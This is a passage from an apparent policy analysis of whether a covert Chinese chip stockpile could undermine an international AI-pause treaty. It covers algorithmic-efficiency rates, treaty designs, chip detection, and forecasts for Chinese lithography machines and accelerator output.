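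The newest estimate, from Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), is lower, at about 2.5-fold a year. It pools four measurements. The main one tracks the compute needed to run a model at a fixed score on graduate-level science questions, so the estimate mostly describes the compute needed to use AI, whereas the others describe the compute needed to train it.

| Estimate | Compute needed for | Fall each year | Range | Years to fall a hundredfold |
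|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tadepalli | Mainly running a model on fixed tasks | 2.5× | 1.5–7.5× | 5 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Training to a given ability | 6× | 1–50× | 2.6 |
| Epoch AI | Training, including post-training | 10× | 2–50× | 2 |
| MIRI | Matching an ability that another model already has | 20× | 2–200× | 1.5 |

A hundredfold fall in the compute needed would bring a capability that now takes 10^26 FLOP down to the draft's limit of 10^24. At the three training rates, this would happen within about three years, which is short for a treaty meant to last decades.

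Algorithmic progress also shortens the time a project needs to collect enough chips. Suppose that some capability today takes 100,000 H100e running for three weeks, and that a covert project receives only 1,000 H100e a year and loses none. With fixed algorithms, the project would need a century. If the required stock fell threefold a year, the project would have enough after a little over three years, when it would own about 3,150 H100e. Even at 1.5-fold a year, it would get there in less than seven years. In both cases, the gap closes mainly because the requirement falls rather than because the stock grows, so people who hold this view are not much reassured by low forecasts of Chinese output.

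### What a ban on research would do to these rates

All the measured rates come from a world where thousands of researchers publish, copy each other and work with rapidly growing clusters. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* reports that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. A strict treaty would stop most of this. The MIRI draft prohibits research that would sharply reduce the compute needed for general-purpose AI, and provides for interviews with researchers and auditors inside high-risk organisations. Barnett (2026) argues in *The Closing Window* that governments would need such restrictions to hold AI back for more than a few months.

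Holding compute down might slow progress even without a research ban, because many improvements help large models much more than small ones. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) retrained older and newer designs at small scale and found that a decade of algorithmic progress gave perhaps a 20-fold gain at 10^16 FLOP, compared with an earlier estimate of 22,000-fold for the whole field. Most of the gain at large scale came from the move to the Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. Some measured progress may therefore come from running a few old ideas on ever larger clusters, and there would be less of it if compute were frozen. The evidence is thin, though, because the experiments stopped at 10^18 FLOP and the conclusions about large models extrapolate five orders of magnitude beyond that.

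A secret team would also have to do without other researchers' published work. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff and think that a few hundred people are critical to frontier development. Intelligence services could watch many of them, and might notice if a government gathered some of them for a secret programme.

Researchers have often invented better algorithms with little hardware. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogued 36 pre-training innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimated the compute behind each from the original papers. About half would have been possible on no more than eight H100s, and nine took a negligible number of operations. These figures leave out failed experiments and many later tests at larger scale, and the requirements have been more than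 doubling each year. If that continued, the median innovation in 2028 would take about 1,000 H100s. A covert project with a few thousand H100e could do a good deal of research at that level, although each experiment would take chips away from its main training run.

AI systems that do research would weaken a ban on human researchers much further. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues thought it was not obvious that existing models could do much by themselves to advance the creation of superintelligence. That judgement now looks outdated, because by October 2026, as Tadepalli notes, AI companies were reporting that their own models sped up their research. A covert project could use any such model it had obtained before the treaty.

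Tadepalli tested whether AI research could keep accelerating with a fixed number of chips and researchers. In the model, AI must take over research tasks fast enough that the remaining human work does not slow progress too much. Each chip must also do more research as software improves, because otherwise a fixed stock is spread more thinly over the automated tasks. Both conditions held in 49 percent of simulations, though Tadepalli cautions that this is not a probability. The model also leaves out the chips needed for experiments and training, which would be a small hidden project's scarcest resource. Phil Trammell adds in a July 2026 report, listed in Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, that difficulty dividing work among millions of automated researchers could delay an acceleration even after AI does all the research.

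Nobody has measured algorithmic progress under a ban, and it would probably be slower than any central estimate in the table. Even a 1.5-fold rate would still matter over a long pause. If AI did most of the research, a ban might hardly slow a determined state.

### From a broken limit to a decisive advantage

Training a model with more than 10^24 FLOP would breach the treaty, but would not by itself give China anything others lacked. The draft lets people keep using models that predate the agreement, including those trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. A covert model trained with 10^24 FLOP and today's methods would be weaker than many of those models. To gain a lead, China would have to train a model well beyond the best existing ones. By the arithmetic above, repeating a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP would take nearly four months with 100,000 H100e, and more than 40 years with 770 H100e.

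Better algorithms would shorten those times, but the fastest measured rates of algorithmic progress come from developers catching up to existing models. Part of that speed comes from distillation, in which developers train a small model on the outputs of a stronger one. In an early example that Epoch AI describes, distillation kept 97 percent of a model's abilities with 3 percent of its original training compute. A project trying to pass the frontier has no stronger model to copy. MIRI distinguishes the two cases and does not present its 16- to 60-fold range as a measure of progress at the frontier.

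The project would also need chips for the failed runs and experiments that come before a successful model, and for running the model afterward. Barnett notes in *The Closing Window* that a model trained on 10,000 or 100,000 chips can run on only a few. Running thousands of copies for research or cyber operations would take many more.

MIRI's fear would apply even if China had no lead in AI. If a superintelligence could kill everyone, including its owner, the only question would be whether the hidden stock of chips was large enough to train one. Since nobody knows how many chips that would take, the argument supports caution much better than it supports any particular number of years.

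Someone who fears Chinese dominance has to show more, because other countries would still own chips. If the project had 100,000 H100e and secret research made its algorithms ten times as efficient as everyone else's, it would have the equivalent of a million H100e, against a frozen world stock of at least 43 million. To match that stock, its algorithms would have to be 430 times as efficient as everyone else's. That would take five and a half years of unshared progress at threefold a year, or about two and a half years at tenfold a year.

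## The case that the answer depends on how much compute the treaty leaves to others

A hidden Chinese project with 100,000 H100e could be a nuisance or a serious rival, depending on how many chips everyone else still has. That would depend largely on the treaty, whose members could destroy the world's chips, guard them, or let their number grow under inspection.

This view comes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group headed by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, which published the scenario *AI 2040: Plan A* in July 2026. Semafor reports that the group wants the United States and China to cooperate on a temporary pause in frontier AI research. In the discussion after the release, the group wrote that a covert project with about 100,000 chips would gain little strategic advantage under Plan A, but might gain an advantage under Plan S, a treaty that shut AI development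 down.

### Plan A and Plan S

Under Plan A, the two governments would jointly control the supply of new chips, find the existing ones, and move nearly all of them into data centres that both sides audit. The number of declared chips would then keep growing quickly. Regulators would hold back better algorithms, and companies would have to publish the ones they found. The two countries would raise a shared limit on AI abilities together, then pause in the mid-2030s at about the level of top human experts. In the scenario, superintelligence arrives in 2040. The group projects that it would arrive in 2030 without a deal.

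Relying on chips for progress is partly a defence against hidden projects, because a covert team could use a leaked algorithm immediately but could not copy a new data centre.

Plan S would ban AI research in all major countries for an unspecified time. The AI Futures Project's main objection is that such a deal would probably break down eventually and the race would resume. One reader added that Plan S seems to let chip factories and chip research continue, so the race might resume with far more computing power than before. That reader wanted to cut the number of chips and factories instead. The AI Futures Project thinks a variant of Plan S that dismantles the chip supply might be as good as Plan A or better.

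The MIRI draft treaty falls between the two, since Scher and colleagues would guard existing chips and allow modest production.

### How many chips could stay hidden

In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of Plan A, explains the estimate that the two governments could find 98.5 percent of existing chips. Most are in data centres that use as much electricity as a power plant produces, and the sales records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC would lead inspectors to most of the others. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising an interview with Kokotajlo, give a similar figure of about 99 percent for the share of AI computing power in large data centres that governments could declare.

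The missing 1.5 percent is close to a worst case. In the plan's modelling, a competent Chinese effort that began a year before the deal could divert 0.1 to 1.4 percent without leaving unambiguous evidence. Alexander writes that a project with the hidden 1.5 percent would need "somewhere north of a decade" to reach an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems do the research that improves them and progress becomes very fast.

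Alexander treats untrackable computing power as a separate problem and puts it a few decades away. Chips and algorithms keep improving, so a university's ordinary hardware might one day be enough to train a dangerous AI, and inspectors could not find every such machine. For now, according to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, training one frontier model on consumer devices would take 5 to 10 percent of the world's phones and computers. The largest successful decentralised training run so far reached about 0.1 percent of frontier scale.

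One reader asked why a hidden project would need more than ten years to finish what an open race would finish in about one. The AI Futures Project replied that computing power is a key driver of progress. In its scenario, the hidden project has about 500,000 H100e, while the world has about 200 million at the start of 2029 and uses half of them for AI research. The hidden project would therefore have 1/200 as much computing power for research as everyone else combined. The world total is plausible, because if sales kept growing 2.5-fold a year, the 43 million H100e expected at the end of 2026 would grow to more than 200 million two years later.

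The estimate of a decade is much less certain. It comes from a model of AI progress that nobody can yet check against a real pause, and Plan A would give the covert team nearly every algorithm that legal companies discovered. The group accepts that leaks matter, which is one reason it wants progress to come from chips. One of the plan's writers considers hidden projects much more worrying if the deal starts after AI has begun to automate research, because they would then start closer to the goal.

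### The same hidden stock in three worlds

Suppose China hides 100,000 H100e and the treaty leaves everyone else with 100 million, 1 million or 100,000. On current growth, the world would have about 100 million at the end of 2027. To get down to 1 million, treaty members would have to destroy about 98 percent of the chips expected to exist at the end of 2026. To get down to 100,000, they would have to destroy 99.8 percent.

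The table shows how much more efficient the hidden project's algorithms would have to be to make up for its smaller stock. The last two columns show how long that would take if the project's secret research outpaced everyone else's by 1.5-fold or threefold a year.

| Declared stock in H100e | Hidden share of all chips | Efficiency lead needed to draw level | Time at 1.5× a year | Time at 3× a year |
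|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 0.1% | 1,000× | 17 years | 6 years |
| 1 million | 9% | 10× | 6 years | 2 years |
| 100,000 | 50% | None | None | None |

Under Plan A, the first row would get steadily worse for the hidden project. In that scenario, the declared stock grows about fivefold a year from 2030 to 2033, so the project's stock would have to grow just as fast to stay at 0.1 percent.

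The table assumes that the other countries can use their chips. If a shutdown kept those chips in guarded storage, the larger stock would give its owners no advantage until they discovered the project and restarted the chips.

### Three meanings of "decisive"

Arguments about whether a hidden stock would be decisive often mix up three different tests.

One test is whether the project could break a legal limit. With 100,000 H100e, it could pass the MIRI draft's absolute limit within hours, regardless of the size of the declared stock.

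Another test is whether the project would have a large share of the world's computing power. This matters most if the treaty collapses into a race, or if the winner is whoever can run the most copies of a good model. By this test, 100,000 H100e would be trivial if others had 100 million, but formidable if they had 100,000.

The hardest test to apply is whether the project has enough computing power to automate AI research, because nobody knows how much that takes. Destroying other countries' chips would change what the hidden project gained by reaching that point, though it would not directly bring the project closer to it. Under Plan A, other countries would have AIs at the level of top human experts from the mid-2030s, although regulators would restrict their use in AI research. Under Plan S, nobody else would have them.

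The AI Futures Project has this test in mind when it worries about Plan S. It imagines a world in 2040 that has adapted to having no advanced chips, where talks on restarting AI safely have stalled. A covert project with 100,000 chips has made its algorithms 10 to 100 times more efficient since 2030. That covert project is a few years from fully automating AI research, and would probably have a superintelligence a few years after that.

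A tenfold to hundredfold gain over ten years is about 1.3-fold to 1.6-fold a year, slower than any central estimate of algorithmic progress today. That gain would make 100,000 H100e as useful as 1 million to 10 million with the older algorithms. Whether that is enough to automate AI research is a guess, and the group said it was not obvious which treaty would be better.

### Whether dismantling would weaken a hidden project

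The group was replying to a critic who wanted the United States, its allies and China to destroy many of their chips, along with the factories, the EUV machines and the equipment that makes them. The critic trusted governments to control physical objects far more than to judge which algorithms were safe. If the deal failed, rebuilding the industry and training frontier models again would take 10 to 20 years, leaving time to negotiate another.

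The critic also thought hidden projects would be weaker in that world. The critic estimated that most chips would fail after about five years, and a hidden project could not buy replacements. Spies would probably discover it, and countries that had just blown up their own factories would be willing to bomb it. Even a project that built the smartest AI in the world would need robots, drones and more chips to dominate anyone, and other countries would notice it building them. The critic made an exception for a superintelligence able to build invincible weapons in a basement.

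Another participant disputed the further claim that neither government would want to cheat because both would fear AI. In simple two-player models, each country gains power by going somewhat beyond the agreed limit. If both feared AI more, they would agree on a lower limit, but each would still be tempted to exceed it. The critic answered that countries sometimes keep their commitments anyway.

The point about replacements is strong against a project that relies on smuggled Nvidia chips but much weaker against one with its own factory. If chips lasted five years, a hidden plant making 20,000 H100e a year could maintain a stock of 100,000 indefinitely. Dismantling would therefore have to include China's own toolmakers as well as its imported machines, and any factory inspectors missed would become far more valuable once the others were gone.

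### What a growing stock would give a cheater

Plan A leaves much more computing power in the world for someone to seize. The same critic argued that a covert team with a superior AI could use it to plan how to capture a few percent of the declared clusters, then connect the AI to an economy already full of robots. Two percent of 100 million H100e is 2 million, or 20 times the hidden stock in the example. The team would need its own chips only to develop the AI.

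In Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, Tom Davidson compares the growing stock of declared computing power to dry tinder. He calculates from the plan's growth rates that the stock would grow about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. By the plan's own estimate, each tenfold increase would make an intelligence explosion about five times faster. If the deal collapsed in 2033, an explosion that would otherwise have taken a year might take two weeks. In 2040 it might take less than a day. Anyone who broke the deal could also start using every technique that had been published but banned.

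That growth may not happen. A hundredfold increase from 200 million H100e is 20 billion, which would need about 29 terawatts at the H100's 1.45 kilowatts per chip. The world now generates about 3.5 terawatts of electricity on average. Newer chips are more efficient, and in the scenario AI and robots build power plants very quickly, but the growth is still a very large assumption. Readers raised similar doubts about power, memory and factories, and the AI Futures Project replied that these bottlenecks would not be tight enough to prevent it. If growth were slower, there would be less tinder. The hidden project would still be small, because its 500,000 H100e is a quarter of one percent of 200 million.

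Plan A would deter cheating by threatening to destroy the cheater's computing power. American data centres would be in Mongolia, within reach of Chinese weapons, and Chinese ones would be in Canada. The chips would also stop working without regular encrypted messages from the other country. Davidson doubts that a government would carry out the threat, and a few days of hesitation might be too long. If the United States cheated, China would have to sacrifice its own data centres to destroy the American ones, and factories and robots on both sides would probably be destroyed too.

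Both countries would also keep some chips in reserve, out of the other's reach, in roughly the proportions they held before the deal. Forethought puts China's share of these reserves at 8 percent and the American share at 80 percent. If each side destroyed the other's declared data centres in 2040, China's computing power would fall from a little over half of the American total to a tenth of it. A hidden Chinese stock would then matter more, because it would add to a much smaller total.

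Davidson leans towards starting the other way round, by banning new data centres and chip factories and letting algorithms improve slowly. Governments could permit more chips later, but it would be hard to persuade them to destroy chips they had already built. The drawback is that a covert team can steal better algorithms. Davidson suggests tighter security, algorithms that work only at very large scale, and software designed to run badly on a covert project's hardware. These measures would help less against a state with good researchers of its own than against a team that depended on stolen work.

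An all-domestic chip industry would make any of these designs harder to enforce. The estimate that inspectors could find 98.5 percent of chips covers only those that exist when the deal begins. For new chips, Alexander relies on there being only a few known factories that can make them. An undeclared Chinese factory using Chinese tools would add to the hidden stock every year. If it made 100,000 H100e a year and none failed, it would produce 500,000 in five years. That would equal 0.25 percent of a declared stock of 200 million, or half of a declared stock that dismantling had reduced to 1 million.

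## When Chinese lithography machines will be ready, and how many will be built

An undeclared Chinese factory can't add to a hidden stock until Chinese companies can build the machines to equip it. Lithography machines, which use light to print circuit patterns on silicon wafers, are the hardest to build. Chinese toolmakers supplied over 40 percent of the etching and deposition equipment that Chinese chip factories bought in 2025, but only 18 percent of the lithography equipment, according to *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026). Most of that 18 percent went to packaging plants or to factories making older chips.

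China still depends on ASML's machines to make advanced chips. China imported about 180 DUV machines of all kinds between 2021 and 2024, and its foundry SMIC makes 7-nanometre chips on ASML's immersion machines. All-domestic production of accelerators can start only when Chinese immersion machines can do the same work. Growth after that depends on how many of these machines Chinese companies build each year.

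### A forecast from ASML's history

*A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*, published by the AI Futures Project and The Substrate in June 2026, is one of the few detailed public forecasts. It estimates when Chinese immersion DUV machines that can make 7-nanometre chips and Chinese EUV machines that can make 5-nanometre chips will be in large-scale commercial use, rather than when they will first print a few working chips in a laboratory.

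ASML has 98.7 percent of the immersion market and is the only company that sells EUV machines, so the forecasters based their forecast on its history. They measured how long ASML and its customers took to get from an early stage to commercial production, then added that time to the date when China reached a similar stage.

Researchers used two methods to estimate when Chinese lithography machines will be ready. The industry method starts from the year work on the technology began. The product method starts from the best Chinese machine of 2025 and the ASML machine it most resembles.

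| Machine | Method | Interval in ASML's history | Chinese starting point | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immersion DUV | Industry, earliest | 1988–2018, 30 years | 2002, founding of the toolmaker SMEE | 2032 |
| Immersion DUV | Industry, latest | 1991–2018, 27 years | 2011, SMEE's first DUV machine | 2038 |
| Immersion DUV | Product, earliest | 2007–2015, 8 years | 2025, Yuliangsheng's prototype | 2033 |
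| Immersion DUV | Product, latest | 2007–2018, 11 years | 2025, Yuliangsheng's prototype | 2036 |
| EUV | Industry, earliest | 1997–2020, 23 years | 2015, "Made in China 2025" plan | 2038 |
| EUV | Industry, latest | 1997–2020, 23 years | 2021, start of serious work | 2044 |
| EUV | Product, earliest | 2008–2020, 12 years | 2025, Shenzhen prototype | 2037 |
| EUV | Product, latest | 2006–2020, 14 years | 2025, Shenzhen prototype | 2039 |

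Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE) is China's oldest lithography company. Yuliangsheng is a younger start-up linked to Huawei, and SMIC has been testing Yuliangsheng's 28-nanometre immersion machine since September 2025. The forecasters judged this machine to be about as good as ASML's 2007 machines. ASML shipped its first immersion machine suited to 7 nanometres, the NXT:1980Di, in 2015, and TSMC began commercial 7-nanometre production with immersion machines in 2018. At the same pace, China would reach these two milestones in 2033 and 2036. The immersion forecasts cluster around 2035, and the EUV forecasts extend to 2040 and beyond.

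Both product dates depend on ASML's history and on a judgement about which old ASML machine the secret Chinese prototype resembles. Matching the prototype to ASML's machines of 2004 instead would push both dates back by three years. The industry method has a different weakness, as the forecasters acknowledge, because ASML grew out of an existing research effort at Philips, while SMEE started more or less from scratch.

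ASML's intervals also depended on how fast chipmakers advanced, not only on engineering. In 2007 no chipmaker was ready to make 7-nanometre chips, and ASML improved its machines as the industry moved down one generation at a time. SMIC already has a working 7-nanometre process on ASML machines and wants a Chinese replacement now, so part of ASML's eleven years may not apply to Chinese toolmakers.

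### Reasons to move the dates

The AI Futures Project presents these dates as a starting point and lists reasons to expect China to be faster or slower than ASML. China can skip ASML's dead ends, such as the liquid xenon ASML tried for its EUV light source before settling on tin droplets. It can also take apart imported machines, buy second-hand parts and hire former ASML employees. People in the government's EUV project told Reuters that the prototype would have been "nearly impossible" without those employees. Chinese hackers have also broken into ASML several times.

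China also has more money and more customers waiting than ASML had. The third phase of its main state chip fund has about $48 billion, and lithography is among its targets. The AI Futures Project thinks Chinese demand could exceed 100 EUV machines a year, while early demand for ASML's machines was in the tens. AI may help too, mainly with software and simulation, though engineers would still have to test the machines on real wafers.

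Those tests are also the main reason to expect delay. A toolmaker improves its machine by watching it run in a working factory, and Chinese chipmakers have been reluctant to give up production time to inferior machines. SMEE has sold very few of its 90-nanometre machines. In 2023 a Chinese semiconductor executive told the *Financial Times* that no chipmaker had dared to switch on such a machine in its factory. ASML worked closely with TSMC, Intel and Samsung to develop EUV, and all three invested in it. SMIC has less experience than any of them.

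China's suppliers are also weaker, and one lagging part can delay the whole machine. ASML could rely on Zeiss for optics and Trumpf for lasers, both already world leaders, whereas many Chinese suppliers grew out of university projects.

The reasons for delay seem to apply more to EUV than to immersion DUV. China has to develop the whole technology for EUV, while for immersion DUV it has plenty of ASML machines to study and a government that can order chipmakers to cooperate. Chipmakers must now buy at least half the equipment for new capacity from Chinese suppliers, which guarantees the toolmakers some customers.

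### The machines reported in 2026

A month after the forecast, The Information's *China Begins Mass Production of Homegrown DUV Chip Tools* reported that a state-backed company in Shanghai had started making immersion machines. Reuters then identified the company as Shanghai Aishengna Electronic Technology Group (The Straits Times, *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says*, 2026). Two state-owned shareholders set up Aishengna in 2023, and it has taken in teams from Yuliangsheng and SMEE. It planned to make about five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027 for SMIC, Hua Hong, another foundry, and the memory maker CXMT.

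Aishengna had delivered its first five machines by the end of July, according to DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026), and chipmakers were testing them for 28-nanometre production. ASML shipped 131 immersion machines in 2025, by Tom's Hardware's count, so Aishengna's five equal less than 4 percent of that number.

There is little evidence for any of this. Reuters got the company's name, Aishengna, from one anonymous source, and the company has no website. By early August nobody had shown a machine in public or published its speed or overlay (how accurately it lines up each pattern with the ones beneath). For comparison, ASML's best immersion machine processes 330 wafers an hour with an overlay of 2.5 nanometres.

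Most of the parts in the immersion DUV machines are Chinese, but some critical ones come from Japan, and delays at Chinese suppliers slowed production this year, according to TrendForce's *China Reportedly Mass-Produces Immersion DUV Tools* (2026). The Japanese parts make the machines vulnerable to export controls and give inspectors foreign sales records to check.

In November, SMEE said that its new front-end machines, which print circuits on wafers, were moving into volume production and that more than 90 percent of their key components were Chinese (DIGITIMES, *China's lithography ambitions gain ground as SMEE claims 90% local sourcing*, 2026). The rest could still include the lens or the laser. There is also reason to be cautious about SMEE's claims, because in 2023 one of its shareholders announced a 28-nanometre machine and then deleted the post. *Breakthroughs or Boasts?*, from the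 Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, explains that Chinese companies and local governments gain funding and recognition by exaggerating their progress. That warning applies less to the Aishengna reports, which came from anonymous sources rather than a company announcement.

### Whether the reports overturn the forecast

Some press coverage treated the AI Futures Project's forecast, which put commercial-scale Chinese immersion machines in the mid-2030s, as already out of date. ChinaTechNews.com Staff (2026) pointed out in *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* that the forecast was only about a month old when news of mass production broke.

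The reports don't refute the forecast, because a 28-nanometre machine on trial in a factory is not commercial 7-nanometre production. The forecasters already knew that Yuliangsheng was aiming for mass production in 2027, and they expected the machine it sold then to resemble ASML's NXT:1950i. The *Financial Times* made the same comparison. ASML shipped that model in 2009, six years before the NXT:1980Di and nine years before TSMC's 7-nanometre production. If Aishengna's 2026 machine matches the NXT:1950i, the product method gives 2032 to 2035, only a year earlier than before.

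The comparison may be generous. ANI's *China's DUV Tool Jolts Chip Industry, Yield Test Looms* (2026) quotes Korean experts who understood that the Chinese machine has a single wafer stage, so it has to measure each wafer before exposing it. A two-stage machine measures the next wafer while exposing the current one. Analysts at the bank UBS think China's lithography is about where ASML's was in 2004. Adding the same 11 or 14 years, now counted from 2004, to 2026 would give 2037 to 2040. The estimated date therefore depends much more on the choice of comparison than on the July news.

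UBS itself is more optimistic about immersion machines. In September it estimated that China could be making them in high volume between 2028 and 2031, according to TrendForce's *China’s DUV Could Reach High-Volume Production in 2–5 Years* (2026). This fits ASML's history reasonably well. ASML shipped its first immersion machine in 2004, and four years later it expected one immersion model, the XT:1900i, to bring in 80 percent of a quarter's system revenue, as Silicon Semiconductor reported at the time. But making many immersion machines is easier than making ones good enough for commercial 7-nanometre production, so the UBS estimate and the June forecast can both be right.

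Other estimates fall in between. Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis predicted in March that China would have fully domestic DUV machines by 2030. Shim Dae-yong, a former vice-president of the memory maker SK hynix, thinks it will take at least two to three years just to learn whether the new machines suit stable mass production. SK hynix needed that long to get meaningful yields after it adopted ASML's immersion machines.

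Chinese industry leaders have suggested that by 2030 China should have stable 14-nanometre production and a trial 7-nanometre line, both using only domestic equipment. The AI Futures Project thinks this timeline would fit large-scale commercial production in the early 2030s. But the same leaders also called the country's tool industry "small, fragmented, and weak", according to Tom's Hardware (*China's top chip execs claim ASML alternative 'small, fragmented, and weak'*).

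### Starting with poor yields

A treaty would need to cover Chinese machines well before they were commercially competitive, because a government building a secret cluster only needs enough working chips, even if most of the chips it makes are defective. Shim expects early yields of 10 to 20 percent on advanced chips from the Chinese machines, while profitable production usually requires roughly 90 percent. Kim Hyung-jun, who heads a South Korean state chip foundation, pointed out that a government could require manufacturers to use domestic chips, so that chipmakers could keep expanding despite the cost.

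Yields could be this low because of the number of steps. *Shanghai Aishengna named as the maker of China's first domestic immersion DUV* (James, 2026) cites a comparison in which making 7-nanometre chips without EUV takes about 19 multipatterning masks, the templates for layers that a machine builds up in several steps. If each of those masks printed correctly on 90 percent of the dies and nothing else went wrong, only about 14 percent of the dies would work. A 90 percent yield would require each mask to print correctly about 99.5 percent of the time. This calculation is simplified, since faults can cluster on the same dies, but it shows why a small difference in overlay could separate a commercial machine from a nearly useless one.

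At a yield of 15 percent, a factory has to process six times as many wafers for each working chip as it would at 90 percent. A state could afford that. An ASML immersion machine costs nearly 90 million dollars, so 20 of them would cost about 1.8 billion, a small part of the state chip fund. But the factory also needs six times as much time on its lithography machines, and while there are only a few of them, spending more can't increase the time available. Poor yields would hardly delay a project to build 1,000 H100e, but a project to build a million would need a large number of machines.

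The first machines may also be unable to make 7-nanometre chips at any yield. James reports that they can reach 7 nanometres by repeated exposure. Tom's Hardware wrote in March that getting below 10 nanometres with the Yuliangsheng machine would take a redesigned scanner and several more years. The AI Futures Project expects the 2027 version to go somewhat below 28 nanometres with a large loss of yield, but not to reach high-volume 7-nanometre production. If the redesign is necessary, accepting bad yields would bring the start forward by much less.

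The factory needs other equipment and materials too. A coating track spreads light-sensitive resist on each wafer before exposure and develops the pattern afterwards. Tokyo Electron had 89 percent of the market for these machines in 2022, and machines from the Chinese supplier Kingsemi have reached 28 nanometres. Chinese companies supply less than 1 percent of the resist for immersion lithography, and the chairman of one of them expects China to start mass-producing its core advanced resists in five years. The best-known Chinese lithography laser suits machines of the 65- and 90-nanometre generations.

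A government could stockpile foreign tracks and lasers before a treaty took effect, but resist gets used up with every wafer. The start date might therefore depend on when Chinese resist is ready, even if Aishengna's machines improved quickly.

The evidence suggests that China could begin making 7-nanometre chips with only Chinese tools around 2030 if the state disregarded cost, though with poor yields and only a few machines. Commercial production would follow in the early to mid-2030s. Starting in 2028 would require the first machines to perform much better than anyone outside the programme expects.

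### The EUV prototype

EUV would let China print finer patterns in a single exposure instead of several, but a Chinese EUV machine is much further away. In December 2025 Reuters reported that engineers in a secret laboratory in Shenzhen had completed a prototype early that year. It filled almost an entire factory floor and generated EUV light, but had not made a working chip. Its builders used parts from old ASML machines and bought others second-hand. Reuters' sources called it "crude compared to ASML's machines". The government wants it to produce working chips by 2028, but the sources thought 2030 was more realistic.

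The light source is one of the hardest parts. James reports that one Chinese team converts 3.42 percent of its laser's energy into EUV light, but a commercial machine needs about 5.5 percent. Another team, using a different method, has reached around 100 watts, compared with roughly 600 watts for ASML's production machines. A weaker source makes the machine slower because each wafer must be exposed for longer.

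Even if a Chinese EUV machine made its first chip in 2030, volume production would still be years away. ASML shipped its demonstration machines between 2006 and 2008, and TSMC and Samsung put EUV into commercial use in 2019. UBS doubts that China will develop EUV machines within a decade. Ahn Jin-ho, a materials scientist at Hanyang University in Seoul, said in The Star's *China's EUV goals not likely this decade* (2026) that a single demonstration was possible but a machine for high-volume manufacturing was unlikely within ten years. All-domestic output will therefore probably depend on immersion DUV for most of the period to 2040.

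### How many machines a year

ASML's history also gives a rough idea of how fast a toolmaker can expand. It began shipping EUV machines for high-volume production in 2017 and shipped 48 in 2025, an average increase of about five or six a year. Its immersion output is much larger but barely grew, from 129 machines in 2024 to 131 in 2025. Futurum Group's *ASML Q4 FY 2025 Earnings* says that supply, not demand, is limiting immersion shipments this year. ASML plans to raise immersion capacity by 30 percent in 2027 and is considering another 30 percent for 2028.

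The table turns these facts into three illustrative paths for Chinese immersion machines. All start from the reported five machines in 2026.

| Path | 2027 | 2030 | 2035 | 2040 | Total built by 2035 | Total built by 2040 | Total reaches 180 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 5 | 5 | 20 | 35 | 95 | 240 | 2039 |
| Middle | 10 | 25 | 50 | 75 | 275 | 600 | 2033 |
| Fast | 20 | 44 | 130 | 130 | 610 | 1,260 | 2031 |

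On the slow path, China makes five machines a year until 2030 and then raises annual output by three machines each year. This could happen if Japanese parts became unavailable, or if Chinese chipmakers kept buying ASML machines wherever they could. Experience alone doesn't guarantee volume, as Nikon has made lithography machines for decades but sold 11 immersion machines in its 2024 financial year and none in the first three quarters of the next.

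On the middle path, China's yearly output grows by five machines each year, about as fast as ASML expanded EUV production. China's machines would be easier to build than EUV machines, but its suppliers would be weaker than ASML's.

On the fast path, Aishengna meets its target of 20 machines in 2027, and output then grows 30 percent a year until it matches ASML's current output. Chinese chip factories could probably afford the machines. At ASML's price, 130 would cost 11.7 billion dollars, about a fifth of what Goldman Sachs expects the factories to spend on equipment in 2028. But Chinese toolmakers would have to sustain 30 percent growth for seven years, while an experienced company plans for that rate for one year and perhaps a second.

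The middle path looks the most plausible for now, because parts suppliers have slowed production even at five machines a year. If Aishengna ships close to 20 machines in 2027 and chipmakers keep them running, the fast path will become much more likely.

The last column uses 180 because China imported about that many DUV machines between 2021 and 2024. The comparison overstates what the Chinese machines could do, because they would be slower at first and those built before 2030 might never make 7-nanometre chips. Some would also go to CXMT and other memory makers, which need them for ordinary memory as well as HBM. By 2035 the fast path has still produced more than six times as many machines as the slow one, about the same ratio as between a 90 percent yield and a 15 percent one.

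American policy could affect which path China follows. The MATCH Act, introduced in both houses of Congress in April, would ban selling immersion machines to China and servicing those already there. It would also give the Netherlands and Japan 150 days to adopt matching rules. As of late July, the bill had passed the House Foreign Affairs Committee, but no floor vote was scheduled.

A servicing ban would hurt SMIC's current production first. Chinese factories have been preparing for it by hiring independent engineers and buying spare parts on the grey market. Chipmakers avoid Chinese machines mainly because they can still get better ones, and the ban would take away that option. With no ASML machines to buy and the old ones breaking down, SMIC would have to run Aishengna's machines on real wafers, which would give Chinese toolmakers the experience they most need.

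## How many accelerators a year an all-domestic industry could make

China's all-domestic output of advanced accelerators is probably zero today, because its factories still print 7-nanometre chips on ASML machines. Most forecasts count all accelerators made in China, including those made with foreign tools, so they give only an upper limit. An estimate of all-domestic output has to start from the Chinese lithography machines and work forward to finished accelerators.

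### Huawei's output in 2026

Epoch AI based its 2026 forecast for Huawei, 1.5 million accelerators (880,000 H100e), on how many could be built with the memory from each source.

| Chip | Memory | Accelerators | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Ordinary memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Stockpiled and smuggled foreign HBM | 430,000 | 340,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 120,000 |
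| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled foreign HBM | 80,000 | 40,000 |

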